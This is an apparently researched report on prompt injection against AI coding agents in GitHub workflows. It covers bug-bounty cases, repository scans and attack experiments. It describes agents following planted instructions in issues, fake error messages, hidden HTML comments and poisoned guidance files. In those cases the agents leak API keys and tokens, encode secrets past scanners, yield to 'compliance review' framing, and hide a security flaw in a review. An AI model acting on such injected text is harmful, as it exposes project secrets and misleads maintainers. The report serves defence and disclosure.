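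The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which runs Gemini in workflows, has no such restriction. A workflow that starts when an issue is opened can access the repository's secrets no matter who wrote the issue. Guan opened an issue with instructions in the title, then added comments that imitated a section of trusted instructions. Gemini replied with a public comment containing its own API key.

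Neither company removed the agent's excess tools. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, and paid Guan $100. It then blocked the command he had used to list programs and added security advice to its documentation. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix was to add warnings to the instructions Gemini receives (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

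Guan calls Anthropic's approach of blocking one command whack-a-mole, because there are other ways to read the same variables. He recommends allowing only the few tools the agent needs. He is very likely right that blocking one command is a weak defense, though he told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the fix. Google's warnings don't change which tools Gemini can use.

Anthropic told Guan that the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is candid, but odd for a product whose purpose is to read code from people the project may not trust. Teams that install a security reviewer will probably assume it can handle hostile pull requests.

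None of the vendors issued a public advisory or a CVE, the catalogue number security teams use to track a known flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Many projects fix their workflows to a particular version of a component and update only when they hear of a problem, so without a notice they may keep running a vulnerable version. Guan said in Lyons's (2026) *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that he knew of users still doing so.

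Google did publish an advisory for a different flaw in the same product. INCIBE's June entry, *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), lists it with the maximum severity score of 10. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that when the tool ran without a person at the keyboard, it automatically trusted the settings in its working folder. An outsider who got a malicious settings file into that folder could run commands on the machine before the agent's protective sandbox started, without needing to influence the model. Google fixed the flaw in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the workflow component.

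### Checking who started the run

The obvious defence is to block runs triggered by outsiders. A workflow can do this in several ways, each of which checks something slightly different about the person who triggered it.

A **write-permission test** checks with GitHub whether the person starting the run may change the repository. Claude Code Action runs this test by default, and so does OpenAI's component, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. An **allow-list** names accounts that may start the agent, usually in addition to those with write access. This suits a project with a few trusted helpers who don't need to change the code.

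A check on **author association** uses a tag that GitHub attaches to each comment to describe its author's connection with the project. For example, *Claude Code Review*, a workflow from the router software project OpenWrt, starts only when a comment on a pull request contains a set phrase and GitHub lists the author as an owner, member or collaborator. GitHub tests this condition before it starts the job, so a stranger's comment never reaches a runner. The tag is only a rough substitute for a permission test, since a member of a large organisation may not have write access to all of its repositories.

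When these checks work, an outsider has to wait for a maintainer to approve the run and can no longer make repeated attempts at will.

Anthropic's component also lets a maintainer list the users whose comments it passes to Claude, so a trusted person can start the run without Claude also reading strangers' comments. This filter addresses the second of the four conditions for harm, while the permission test addresses the first.

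### When everyone is on the list

The asterisk in Cline's settings was deliberate. Cline wanted an agent that would answer bug reports from the public, and most of the public has no write access. Anthropic's example of a triage workflow contained the same asterisk, with a note that projects needed it if outsiders would be opening issues. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that many projects copied the example and the vulnerability with it.

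The guidance that went with the option was stricter than the example. Anthropic's *Security*, the component's documentation page, calls the option a significant risk and recommends it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found that even this recommended use was unsafe:

- Permission to write to issues covers more than labels. It also lets the holder edit or delete what other people have written.
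- The run needs a key for Anthropic's models, and that key is worth stealing in its own right.
- The component published a summary of each run where anyone could read it, so an outsider could try to get the model to include a secret there.

An attacker could also use a leaked triage token to do harm elsewhere, for example by changing a trusted user's issue before a more powerful agent reads it. In RyotaK's scenario, the attacker ends up controlling the whole repository.

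An identity check can't solve the problem for a workflow that has to serve strangers, so it is safer to accept that anybody can start the run and remove anything an attacker could make it misuse. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, which describes an automated check for workflow files, recommends treating every workflow that starts on a new issue as public, regardless of the settings. It also suggests having agents respond to labels applied by people with write access, but a triage bot that waits for a label can't reply instantly, which is usually its purpose.

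OpenAI's component has the same kind of opening for people, but it is stricter about bots. OpenAI's *Security* says that maintainers must name each additional bot they trust and can't use an asterisk in that setting to admit them all. According to OpenAI's *codex action*, a separate option, off by default, lets bots skip the write-permission test.

### When any bot can pass

A project without the asterisk could still have been open to strangers. In January 2026, RyotaK found that Claude Code Action's permission check let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]", without looking up the account's permissions.

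GitHub adds this ending to the names of *GitHub Apps*, programs that act on the site under their own identity. The developers seem to have assumed that a repository's administrators had installed any app active in it. But anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An outsider who did this passed a test that would have rejected their personal account.

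The component had a second test, which checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human. This test blocked the app in tag mode, where Claude responds when someone mentions it. The component skipped the test in its other mode, agent mode, where Claude carries out a prompt the maintainers wrote in advance, so nothing blocked the app there.

Maintainers had no reason to suspect this. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), in its November 2025 version, already said that apps and bots could not trigger the component by default. If a maintainer read that page, kept the default settings and ran an agent-mode workflow on new issues, the workflow looked restricted, but anyone willing to set up an app could trigger it immediately.

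RyotaK worked out the consequences using Anthropic's own triage workflow for Claude Code, which was more careful than Cline's. It gave Claude only the issue's number and a short list of permitted tools, and had Claude fetch the text with a tool, the pattern Wang and colleagues prefer. RyotaK's issue contained text that looked like an error message from a failed fetch. Claude followed the message's instructions to recover from the apparent error, and read the run's environment variables with a simple file-reading command that Claude Code allowed without approval. It then copied them into the issue using its permitted tool for updating issues.

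The variables included credentials that let a workflow prove its identity to outside services. Claude Code Action normally uses them to obtain a token from Anthropic's servers, and an attacker who stole them could do the same. With that token, an outsider who had only opened an issue could change the repository's code and workflow files.

Claude Code Action's own repository had a similar workflow, which an attacker could have used to add malicious code to the action. RyotaK warns that the code would have spread to every project using it, which would have been much worse than what happened to Cline. He shows a test commit he made with the flaw, but the wider spread is hypothetical. Projects that had fixed their workflow to an exact earlier version would not have picked up the change at once, though many projects don't do that.

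### The repairs to Claude Code Action

RyotaK reported the bot problem on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by applying the human-account test in agent mode too. Maintainers can still list specific bots to let in. The documentation now warns that the component doesn't check the permissions of listed bots, and that an asterisk in the list lets in anyone's app.

The problems with public triage workflows took longer to fix. RyotaK reported them on 17 January, and several rounds of repairs and new bypasses followed between February and April. Anthropic stopped publishing the run summary by default. The command for viewing an issue also accepted full web addresses, so an attacker could get the model to send a secret to an outside server as part of an address. Anthropic put a wrapper around the command that accepts only an issue number. RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 as the first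 with all the fixes, and says Anthropic paid him $4,800 in total and rated the flaws 7.8 on the CVSS scale.

When a maintainer opens the component to people without write access, the component now also tries to remove secrets from the environment of any program Claude starts. On Linux runners with the right software, it isolates those programs so they can't inspect other programs on the machine. These measures would have blocked, or at least complicated, several of the thefts described above. Anthropic says they reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

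The same page advises maintainers to give such workflows only GitHub's automatic token, which expires when the job ends. A personal access token stays the same across runs, so an outsider who can start as many runs as they like might recover it a piece at a time. This danger is specific to immediate triggers, since an attacker who has to wait for a maintainer gets far fewer tries.

RyotaK still advises against opening Claude Code Action to everyone, even when the workflow has no obvious way to send data out. He has reported around 50 flaws that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Most are not specific to workflows, but they are a reason to doubt that a short list of permitted tools will stop an attacker who can keep trying.

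Maintainers can also lose the identity check by accident. Anthropic offers a lower-level component, claude-code-base-action, for people who want to assemble their own setup. It runs the same agent but doesn't check who started the run, so a project that switches to it has to add that check itself.

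## How common are the openings, and how often do attacks work?

Cline's case shows how much an attacker may gain from one issue title, but not how many other projects are open to the same kind of attack. Several teams have tried to find out, and their totals range from a few hundred workflows to more than four thousand, largely because they counted different things.

A workflow is *exposed* if an outsider's text can reach a model in one of its runs. It is *exploitable* if that text could make the run do something harmful. Researchers establish this by reading the workflow closely or by attacking a copy of it. A workflow has been *attacked* only if somebody tried to cause such harm on the real project. Nearly all the measurements are of exposed and exploitable workflows.

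### A scan of 13,392 workflow files

Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows that call at least one AI component, from 10,792 repositories, and searched them using *taint analysis*. Their scanner marks every value an outsider controls, such as an issue's title, and follows the mark as the workflow copies the value. The scanner raises an alert if a marked value reaches somewhere sensitive without passing through an effective guard.

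The sensitive place can be the prompt of a model with tools (the Prompt-to-Agent pattern) or a later step that acts on a model's answer (Prompt-to-Script). Prompt-to-Script is harder to trace because the answer isn't a copy of the prompt, so the scanner treats every answer to a marked prompt as marked too. This assumption is pessimistic, since a model may ignore the outsider's text, but without it the scanner would have found only 103 of its 496 cases. The researchers also ran four other scanners on the same files. All four stopped tracing at the prompt, and none found more than 78 of the cases.

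The new scanner raised 519 alerts. Wang and colleagues read each one and judged 496, or 3.7% of the workflows, to be exploitable. They didn't attack these workflows, and they acknowledge that a path that looks open may not work in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the workflow's runs fail.

Some of the 496 probably matter very little. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496. Of the 343 new ones, the researchers prioritised 187 whose repositories had at least one star (a GitHub user's bookmark) or a record of a successful run. The other 156 apparently had neither. By the time the researchers wrote up their work, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases, including one in nnU-Net, a popular tool for analysing medical scans.

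The scanner also missed some real cases. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, and 13 were genuine.

### Mostly issues, and mostly models without tools

The source was an issue's title or body in 429 of the 496 cases (86.5%), a pull request's title or description in 50, a comment or review in 24, and a branch name or commit detail in 18. Some cases had more than one source. Most of these are immediate triggers, because Wang and colleagues discard any path that needs a maintainer's help.

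Typically, the model had no tools. Prompt-to-Script accounts for 419 cases and Prompt-to-Agent for 103, with 26 showing both. GitHub AI Inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, appears in 393. Aikido had described this component as exposed only if a maintainer switches on its access to GitHub's tools. The scan suggests that this was too narrow, because a workflow with the tools off can still be exposed by what it does with the answer.

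GitHub's template for summarising new issues had this flaw. It used a model to write a summary, then pasted the summary between single quotation marks into a shell command that posted it as a comment. An apostrophe in the summary would end the quotation early, and the shell could run the text after it as commands. An outsider who could influence the wording of the summary might therefore run commands on the machine, with a token that could write to issues. This is ordinary script injection, except that the text passes through a model first. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that the scanner flagged still used the old version.

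The possible harm varies a lot between cases. In 391 cases the path led to an operation that changes something on GitHub, such as adding a label, posting a comment or editing an issue. In 307 it involved a shell or another tool, and in four it allowed data to leave over the network. Wang and colleagues don't rank the cases by severity, so their total includes both workflows that might mislabel an issue and workflows that might run an attacker's commands.

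### Who provides the guards

The scanner found a path in 881 workflows and cleared 362 of them because they had an effective guard. The AI component provided the only guard in 306 of those, the workflow's author provided the only one in 27, and 29 had both kinds. Workflow authors had therefore written an effective check in just 56 of the 881 workflows, and most of the rest depended on whatever protection the AI component provided.

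Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 components that were listed as AI-assisted or turned up in searches, and only 21 let a workflow limit who may start the model. Excluding the 301 that turned out not to use a language model, that is still at most 21 of 732. These counts make the situation look worse than it is, because the 21 include the components from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude Code Action alone appears in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows.

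The difference shows up if one divides the exploitable cases for each component by the number of workflows that use it.

| Component | Checks who started the run? | Workflows using it | Exploitable cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's Codex component | Yes, unless switched off | 492 | 14 | 3% |
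| Claude Code Action | Yes, unless switched off | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two Anthropic components make the most useful comparison, because they run the same agent and only the base version leaves out the check. The gap between them is large, but the check may not explain all of it, because people who assemble their own setup from the base version may build different things than people who install the standard one do.

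The scan also makes Claude Code Action look safer than it is, because it can't detect text that the agent fetches later. It would probably have missed the triage workflow that RyotaK exploited.

A newer survey, *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), searched 196,938 active GitHub repositories in October 2026, each with at least 300 commits. It found coding agents in the workflow histories of 6,345 repositories, of which 4,598 still had an agentic workflow at the latest snapshot. For the 9,265 agentic workflows then in place, it recorded the triggers and any safeguards declared in the workflow files.

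Among workflows that start on an issue or a comment, 85% restrict who can start them. Only 19% explicitly define what the run's token may do, and only 24% of their ready-made agent components are fixed to an exact version. Maintainers seem to rely on controlling who can start a run and do much less to limit what it can do once started.

Workflows that run on a timer, or that someone starts by hand, show the opposite pattern, which makes some sense because a timer has no identity to check. The usual safeguard for issue workflows is therefore largely absent from the runs that make deferred reading possible.

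Restrictions on who can start a workflow are least common among those that use `pull_request_target`, a trigger that can give a run on an outsider's pull request access to secrets. Only 55% of the 327 workflows that use it have such a restriction, which leaves roughly 150 without a declared one.

The 85% is far higher than the 41% of guarded workflows in the earlier scan, but the two studies covered different groups of workflows. Wang and colleagues counted only workflows in which an outsider's text reached something sensitive. Ogenrwot and colleagues left out general-purpose AI components, which probably removed GitHub AI Inference, the largest source of problems in the scan. They also recorded only whether a file contained a restriction, not whether it worked. Claude Code Action's permission check, for example, would have looked sound in January 2026, even though any bot could pass it.

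### Eleven attacks on real workflows

A workflow file can show that a stranger's text reaches a model, but not whether the model will follow the instructions in it. Isbarov and colleagues tested this by running the attacks in throwaway repositories with their GitInject framework.

For most attacks, the framework checks for concrete evidence, such as a token in a public comment. A few attacks are meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, which leaves no such evidence, so a second model judged those reviews and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

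The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used Claude, Codex, Gemini or Cline. Not every attack suits every workflow, so there were 23 combinations, and they ran each one five times on every model they tested it on. In 15 of the 23, the attack worked on at least one model. A typical project shouldn't expect this success rate, because the researchers chose the attacks and counted a combination as a success even if the attack worked only on the weakest model.

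The results by model are more informative. Four of the attacks put instructions in ordinary text (the body of a pull request or an issue), though the two that used issues didn't apply to the Codex workflow. Two others put instructions in a guidance file that the pull request added to the repository.

| Model | Attacks that worked in ordinary text | Attacks that worked in a guidance file |
|---|---|---|
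| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything in ordinary text. Seven of the nine followed both guidance files.

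### Why the guidance file worked

As explained earlier, the likely reason is that the agent software loads the file as operator-level instructions before the review begins. The file is CLAUDE.md for Claude, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini, and Claude Code Action instructs the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md. The model then has no reliable way to detect that a stranger wrote those instructions.

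Isbarov and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the instruction the same and changing only where it appeared. One instruction told Gemini to recover the API key that its own software was using. On each of the three Gemini models, it failed in all five runs when placed in the pull request's body but worked in all five when placed in GEMINI.md. The researchers made 14 such comparisons across the seven models that followed a guidance file. The instruction worked only in the file in ten of them and in both places in the other four.

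The other guidance-file attack suppressed a security warning rather than stealing anything. A pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests, but the module compared secret tokens in a way that leaks information through timing. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file stating that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons. Claude then wrote that the token comparison was handled appropriately and commented only on matters unrelated to security. Without the file, it spotted the flaw. Removing the agent's tools wouldn't prevent this attack, because it succeeds when the agent fails to mention the flaw.

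The choice of model still affects whether an attack works. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both guidance-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend toward resistance, and it would be unwise to count on the next release to solve the problem.

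### GitLab, Hugging Face and the limits of five runs

The weakness isn't specific to GitHub, so the researchers repeated the two Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Instructions in the guidance file worked in all five runs on both sites. The same instructions in the body of the proposal failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub.

On Hugging Face, by contrast, stealing the token through the pull request's body worked in all five runs, and manipulating the review worked in one of five. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the agent there treats the body and the guidance file as equally trustworthy, but they didn't look inside it to check. They wrote both workflows themselves around Claude Code, so the results don't cover GitLab's own AI products.

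That one success in five was unusual. On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. To see whether the results depended on exact wording, the researchers had another model paraphrase each of the two Claude attacks ten times for each location. All 20 guidance-file versions worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all 20 body versions failed.

Even so, five failures are weak evidence of safety. The researchers calculate that an attack that failed five times out of five could still have a success rate as high as 43% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An attack that works one time in ten would fail five times in a row about 59% of the time, and a tester would probably dismiss it. But if the attempts are independent, an outsider who could open 20 issues would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, which matters most for immediate triggers.

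Issue text was by far the most common source in the scan, yet GitInject's issue attacks failed in five of six combinations. The exception was a Cline workflow running GPT-4o mini, which revealed the names of the owner's private repositories. The results may depend partly on what the attacker asks for. GitInject's other issue attack was meant to make the agent post its own token, which a model may well recognise as theft. Khan's issue title, which worked every time, only contained an instruction to install a package. The type of workflow may also matter, since the scan consisted mainly of workflows that misuse a model's answer, whereas GitInject's workflows all ran full agents.

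One attack worked in every workflow where the researchers tried it, including those running Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It filled the pull request's body to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and got the model to write a very long reply at the project owner's expense. With Claude, a successful attempt cost $1.11. A refusal still cost $0.32, because the model had to read the text first. These sums are small, but a stranger can open many pull requests for free.

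The researchers excluded another apparent success from their count, the failing-test attack described earlier, because it never started from an outside fork. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had suggested the attack, correctly identified the log, the permission to abuse and the release tag to move, but didn't account for GitHub's rule about forks. Someone reading the workflow file could easily have made the same mistake and concluded that outsiders could exploit it.

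### An attacker who keeps revising

GitInject mostly measures how often a given text works. A determined attacker would change the text after each failure, and Fendley and colleagues built JAW to do this automatically. JAW runs a copy of the workflow to see where the outsider's text appears in the prompt and what the agent's tools can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then drafts an attack, JAW records how far the agent followed it, and Claude revises the draft. In a credential attack, JAW counts a success only when a made-up secret appears somewhere an outsider could read it.

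The researchers tested JAW on three GitHub workflows with several models each, making nine pairings, and allowed up to ten attempts per trial. JAW succeeded against all nine, averaging between two and six attempts. In one pairing, Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google's own workflow component leaked a credential after an average of six attempts. Isbarov and colleagues had failed to get the same model's key when they asked for it five times in a pull request's body. The two tests used different events and prompts, so they don't contradict each other, but repeated failures with one wording don't show that a workflow is safe.

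Knowing the workflow gave the attacker most of the advantage. Two general jailbreaking methods got past the restrictions only in a workflow without strong limits on its tools. JAW failed in eight of the nine pairings when the researchers withheld the conditions needed to start the agent. But in a public repository, anyone can read those conditions in the workflow file.

In a much larger collection of 112,568 workflows from 55,684 repositories, JAW identified 4,174 that an outsider could hijack. It also found eight such cases among 9,154 public templates for n8n. JAW attacked only copies, so these figures count exploitable workflows and templates, not real attacks.

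The GitHub figure comes to 3.7%, which matches the share Wang and colleagues found only by coincidence. The 13,392 workflows Wang and colleagues studied all called an AI component, whereas Fendley and colleagues gathered workflows from active repositories in general and don't say how many use a model.

Their total is also surprisingly high. In a later survey, Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only about 3% of repositories had ever had an agentic workflow, so it's hard to see how 55,684 ordinary repositories could contain more than 4,000 agentic workflows open to hijacking. The JAW collection may include more small, new projects, which adopt agents more often, and the later survey surely missed some agents, but those differences may not fully explain the gap. The total of 4,174 is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of GitHub workflows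 at risk.

Fendley and colleagues don't divide the total by trigger, but they give the trigger for nine GitHub examples chosen from popular projects and AI components. Six started on a comment, two on a pull request and one on a label. All nine leaked credentials. Six had some protective wording in the prompt, and three of those also used code to limit what the agent could do.

Of the nine cases, only the label case, in Streamlit, has a trigger that clearly depends on a maintainer. It shows that an attack can succeed even when a person has to start the run, but one selected example can't establish how often that happens. None of these studies measures how much less often attacks succeed when a person has to start the run.

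### Attempts on real projects

There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Cline remains the best-documented case. Microsoft observed injection attempts, including the hidden HTML comments mentioned earlier, in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors, but it didn't say how many. Nobody can yet say what share of exploitable workflows attackers have tried to exploit.

Microsoft describes one attempt that got quite far, in a fork of a large open-source documentation project where an AI agent responded to every new issue. The agent could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Someone opened an issue that looked like a request for "diagnostic telemetry". The agent followed the issue's step-by-step instructions to find a certain heading, read the file, add a block of HTML and open a pull request.

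The added HTML contained an invisible image that would have run code in visitors' browsers and sent their login sessions to the attacker, but only if a maintainer or an automatic process had merged the pull request and published the page. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which attacks work. The incident therefore shows that someone was developing these attacks against a live agent, but not that the original project or its visitors were harmed.

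These attempts led Microsoft to test Claude Code Action in its own lab, with the workflow open to people without write access. The protections described earlier covered Claude's shell commands but not its file-reading tool, which could still find the project's Anthropic key. The researchers got past both the model's caution and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets by presenting the task as a compliance review and having Claude alter the key slightly before printing it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the files involved on 5 May.

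## What does a person authorise by labelling, assigning or approving?

Nearly all the attacks measured so far worked without anyone's help. Many projects try to prevent them by requiring a maintainer to start the agent by approving a run, applying a label, assigning an issue, mentioning the agent or opening an editor. Most of these actions had an ordinary meaning before projects connected them to agents. A maintainer who labels an issue "bug" means that the report is genuine, not that a model may safely act on every sentence in it.

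Several of the examples below involve Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Copilot's *cloud agent* works on a task unattended and delivers the result as a pull request. A *codespace* is a development environment that GitHub runs in the cloud.

| What the person does | What they see | What the model receives | What the run can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a workflow run | The changed files, if they follow GitHub's advice | Whatever the workflow passes on, often including the title and description | For a fork's pull request, usually only read; for one by Copilot, possibly use the project's secrets |
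| Applies a label | The issue as the page displays it | Usually the raw title and body | Whatever the workflow's token and secrets allow |
| Assigns an issue to Copilot | The issue as the page displays it | The issue, after GitHub has tried to remove hidden text | Push to one new branch |
| Mentions Copilot on a pull request | The discussion and their own request | The request and the work it refers to | Push to that pull request's branch |
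| Opens a codespace from an issue | A development environment starting up | The issue's description, as an opening prompt | Usually read and change the repository |

### Approving a workflow run

GitHub introduced the approval button before agentic workflows existed. In April 2021, it began requiring someone with write access to approve workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). Projects can now set their own approval requirements.

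GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to inspect the changed files, especially any edits to workflow files. This is a sensible precaution against malicious code, but a pull request can attack a model without containing any. The attacker may put the instruction in the description or the branch name, which a maintainer reading the changed files could easily overlook. If the instruction is in a guidance file, that file will appear among the changes but may look like harmless notes on coding style.

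Mistakenly approving a run on a pull request from a fork usually does little harm, because under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger the run gets a read-only token and no secrets. Approving a run on Copilot's pull request can do more harm, because GitHub warns that these workflows "can be privileged and have access to sensitive secrets". By default, they also wait for a maintainer to click a button.

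In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan contrasts this with Dependabot, the GitHub bot that proposes updates to a project's packages. GitHub gives Dependabot a separate set of secrets, but it relied on manual approval alone for Copilot.

An outsider might gain more by getting Copilot to write some code than by submitting the same code themselves. If a maintainer assigns the outsider's issue to Copilot and then approves the workflows on the resulting pull request, code that the outsider influenced can run with the project's secrets. It would not have had those secrets in a pull request from the outsider's fork. GitHub doesn't let the person who requested the work approve the pull request itself, but anyone with write access can approve its workflow runs. Maintainers can also turn off workflow approval, which lets the code run without anyone having to review it first.

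### What a label means to a workflow

In GitHub's agentic workflows, a workflow author can make a label such as "deploy" a command that starts the agent. Whoever applies it probably knows that something will happen. But GitHub also describes workflows that start on labels people use for sorting, and its example lists "bug", "critical" and "security". A volunteer tidying the backlog could start a dozen runs without realising it. A maintainer who adds "security" to get a person to look carefully at an issue might also start an agent on it.

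A run triggered by a label gets the workflow's token and secrets no matter who applied the label. If a project lets helpers label issues without giving them write access, and the workflow doesn't check for write access, a helper can start a run that has more permissions than they do.

GitHub's *integrity filter* lets maintainers use labels to vouch for text. It ranks material by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it, then keeps anything below a chosen rank away from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists the ranks from highest to lowest: merged code; material from owners, members and collaborators; material from other contributors; and material from newcomers with no history. In a public repository, an agent limited to "approved" material would not see a stranger's issue.

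Maintainers can make exceptions by naming labels that raise an item to the approved rank. GitHub describes such a label as a signal from a trusted reviewer that the content is safe for the agent.

A dedicated label makes the decision clearer, provided that the project uses it only to approve text for the agent. If maintainers choose "bug" instead because they want the agent to work on confirmed bugs, the filter will treat their judgement that a bug is real as a judgement that the text is safe. A dedicated label still doesn't solve the problem of hidden text.

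### Who gives the order when a maintainer assigns an issue?

*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (Zhade, 2025) explains that when someone assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent works for the person who assigned the issue rather than the person who wrote it. Only people with write access can assign Copilot, and it works within the permissions they grant. GitHub also lists the assigner as co-author of Copilot's commits, so the project's history may credit a maintainer for work whose details a stranger wrote.

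GitHub limits what can go wrong after someone assigns an issue to Copilot. Copilot can push only to its own new branch, and a person must review and merge the result. A firewall restricts its internet access. Copilot never receives comments from people without write access, and GitHub says it filters out hidden text, including HTML comments. Copilot still has to read the assigned issue, even if an outsider wrote it, because the issue describes the task.

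In Guan's attack on Copilot, the issue page showed a short request to debug something. The rest of the instructions were in an HTML comment, visible only in the issue's raw text. Guan says the victim sees only the harmless request and assigns the issue to Copilot by hand, and SecurityWeek also describes the assignment as manual. Copilot then listed the programs running on its machine and their environment variables, saved the list in a file and opened a pull request containing it.

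GitHub had three further protections in place, and none of them stopped the theft:

- GitHub removed sensitive variables from the shell that Copilot used. Other programs on the machine still had them, and the list included those programs.
- A scanner checked Copilot's changes for secrets. The hidden instructions had Copilot encode the list first, so the scanner didn't recognise the tokens.
- The firewall blocked unfamiliar destinations. It had to allow GitHub itself, because Copilot delivers its work there.

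The file contained four credentials. Guan was demonstrating the flaw, so the result doesn't indicate how often a real maintainer would make the assignment.

GitHub at first closed Guan's report, saying it couldn't reproduce the problem, which it called a known issue without significant risk. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to keep those variables away from the agent. GitHub reopened the report, paid him $500 and described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict further. Techzine notes that in March GitHub had published plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic in GitHub Actions.

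It's unclear why the hidden comment reached Copilot. Zhade wrote in November 2025 that GitHub tried to remove such text, and Guan published his attack in April 2026. Guan doesn't say when he ran the test, so he may have run it before the filter existed, or the filter may have missed the comment. He advises projects to look for hidden comments in issues they have already assigned to Copilot.

Removing hidden text is still a good defence, because it brings what the model reads closer to what the person saw. But it does not protect against a visible instruction that the person fails to recognise as one.

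### A routine request that perhaps nobody read

In *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma in July 2026, Levi describes an attack that used visible text. The target was a GitHub agentic workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

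Noma's issue looked like a note from a sales executive following up on a customer meeting. Its ordinary requests included a question about the contents of the README, or introductory file, in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused an instruction when Noma gave it on its own, but complied when the same instruction began with a linking word that made it look like part of the existing task.

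A maintainer might also have missed the problem. To notice it, they would have to know that the repository was private, that the agent could read it and that the reply would be public. Noma's test doesn't show whether a person would have noticed, because apparently no person made the assignment.

Expert Insights doesn't say who assigned the issue, but Levi writes that "a GitHub automation" did. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) agrees, adding that no human signs off before the agent acts. Levi's account is the most direct evidence, so an automation probably started the published run. He doesn't say which automation or who configured it. Noma ran the test in its own repositories, so it probably set up both the assignment and the workflow that followed.

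If an automation assigns every new issue, an outsider can start the agent by opening one. GitLost is therefore better classed as having an immediate trigger, even though "assigned" in a workflow file suggests that a person decided to start the agent. Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers, so the assignment probably made little difference. He calls the attacker "unauthenticated", a slight exaggeration because opening an issue on GitHub requires an account.

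Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing it. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, that GitHub had not added it, and that GitHub didn't answer The Register's questions. Forkast says GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no security advisory or public statement. Both reports could be true if GitHub made the update after The Next Web's article came out.

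GitHub already advised giving agents as few permissions as possible. Noma's workflow needed to read and answer issues in one public repository. Without access to the private repository, it would have had no private file to leak.

### Mentioning an agent in a comment

A maintainer who asks Copilot to change a pull request knows what the request says, but Copilot also needs the surrounding work to make sense of it. If the pull request came from an outsider, that work includes the outsider's code and any comments in it. GitHub filters out what outsiders wrote in the discussion, but Copilot still has to read the files to do the job. Mentioning Copilot also gives it write access to the pull request's branch, so it may be editing the same files that contain the outsider's instructions.

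Custom workflows can pass on different material, such as the body of the issue in the Cline workflow described earlier.

In August 2026 GitHub (2026) added another kind of mention, in which a project chooses a phrase and any comment containing it starts a Copilot automation. One of GitHub's suggested uses is investigating error logs. A shorter command makes the agent depend more on other people's text to work out what to do. For example, a maintainer might type two words under a bug report, and the agent would then rely mainly on a log that an outsider had pasted in.

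According to GitHub, these automations by default ignore events from people without write access, so a stranger can't start one by typing the phrase. GitHub attributes an automation's code and pull requests to the person who created the automation, who may not have written the comment or even seen the issue. One person can therefore start the run while another person's name appears on the result, and perhaps neither of them wrote the text that steered the run.

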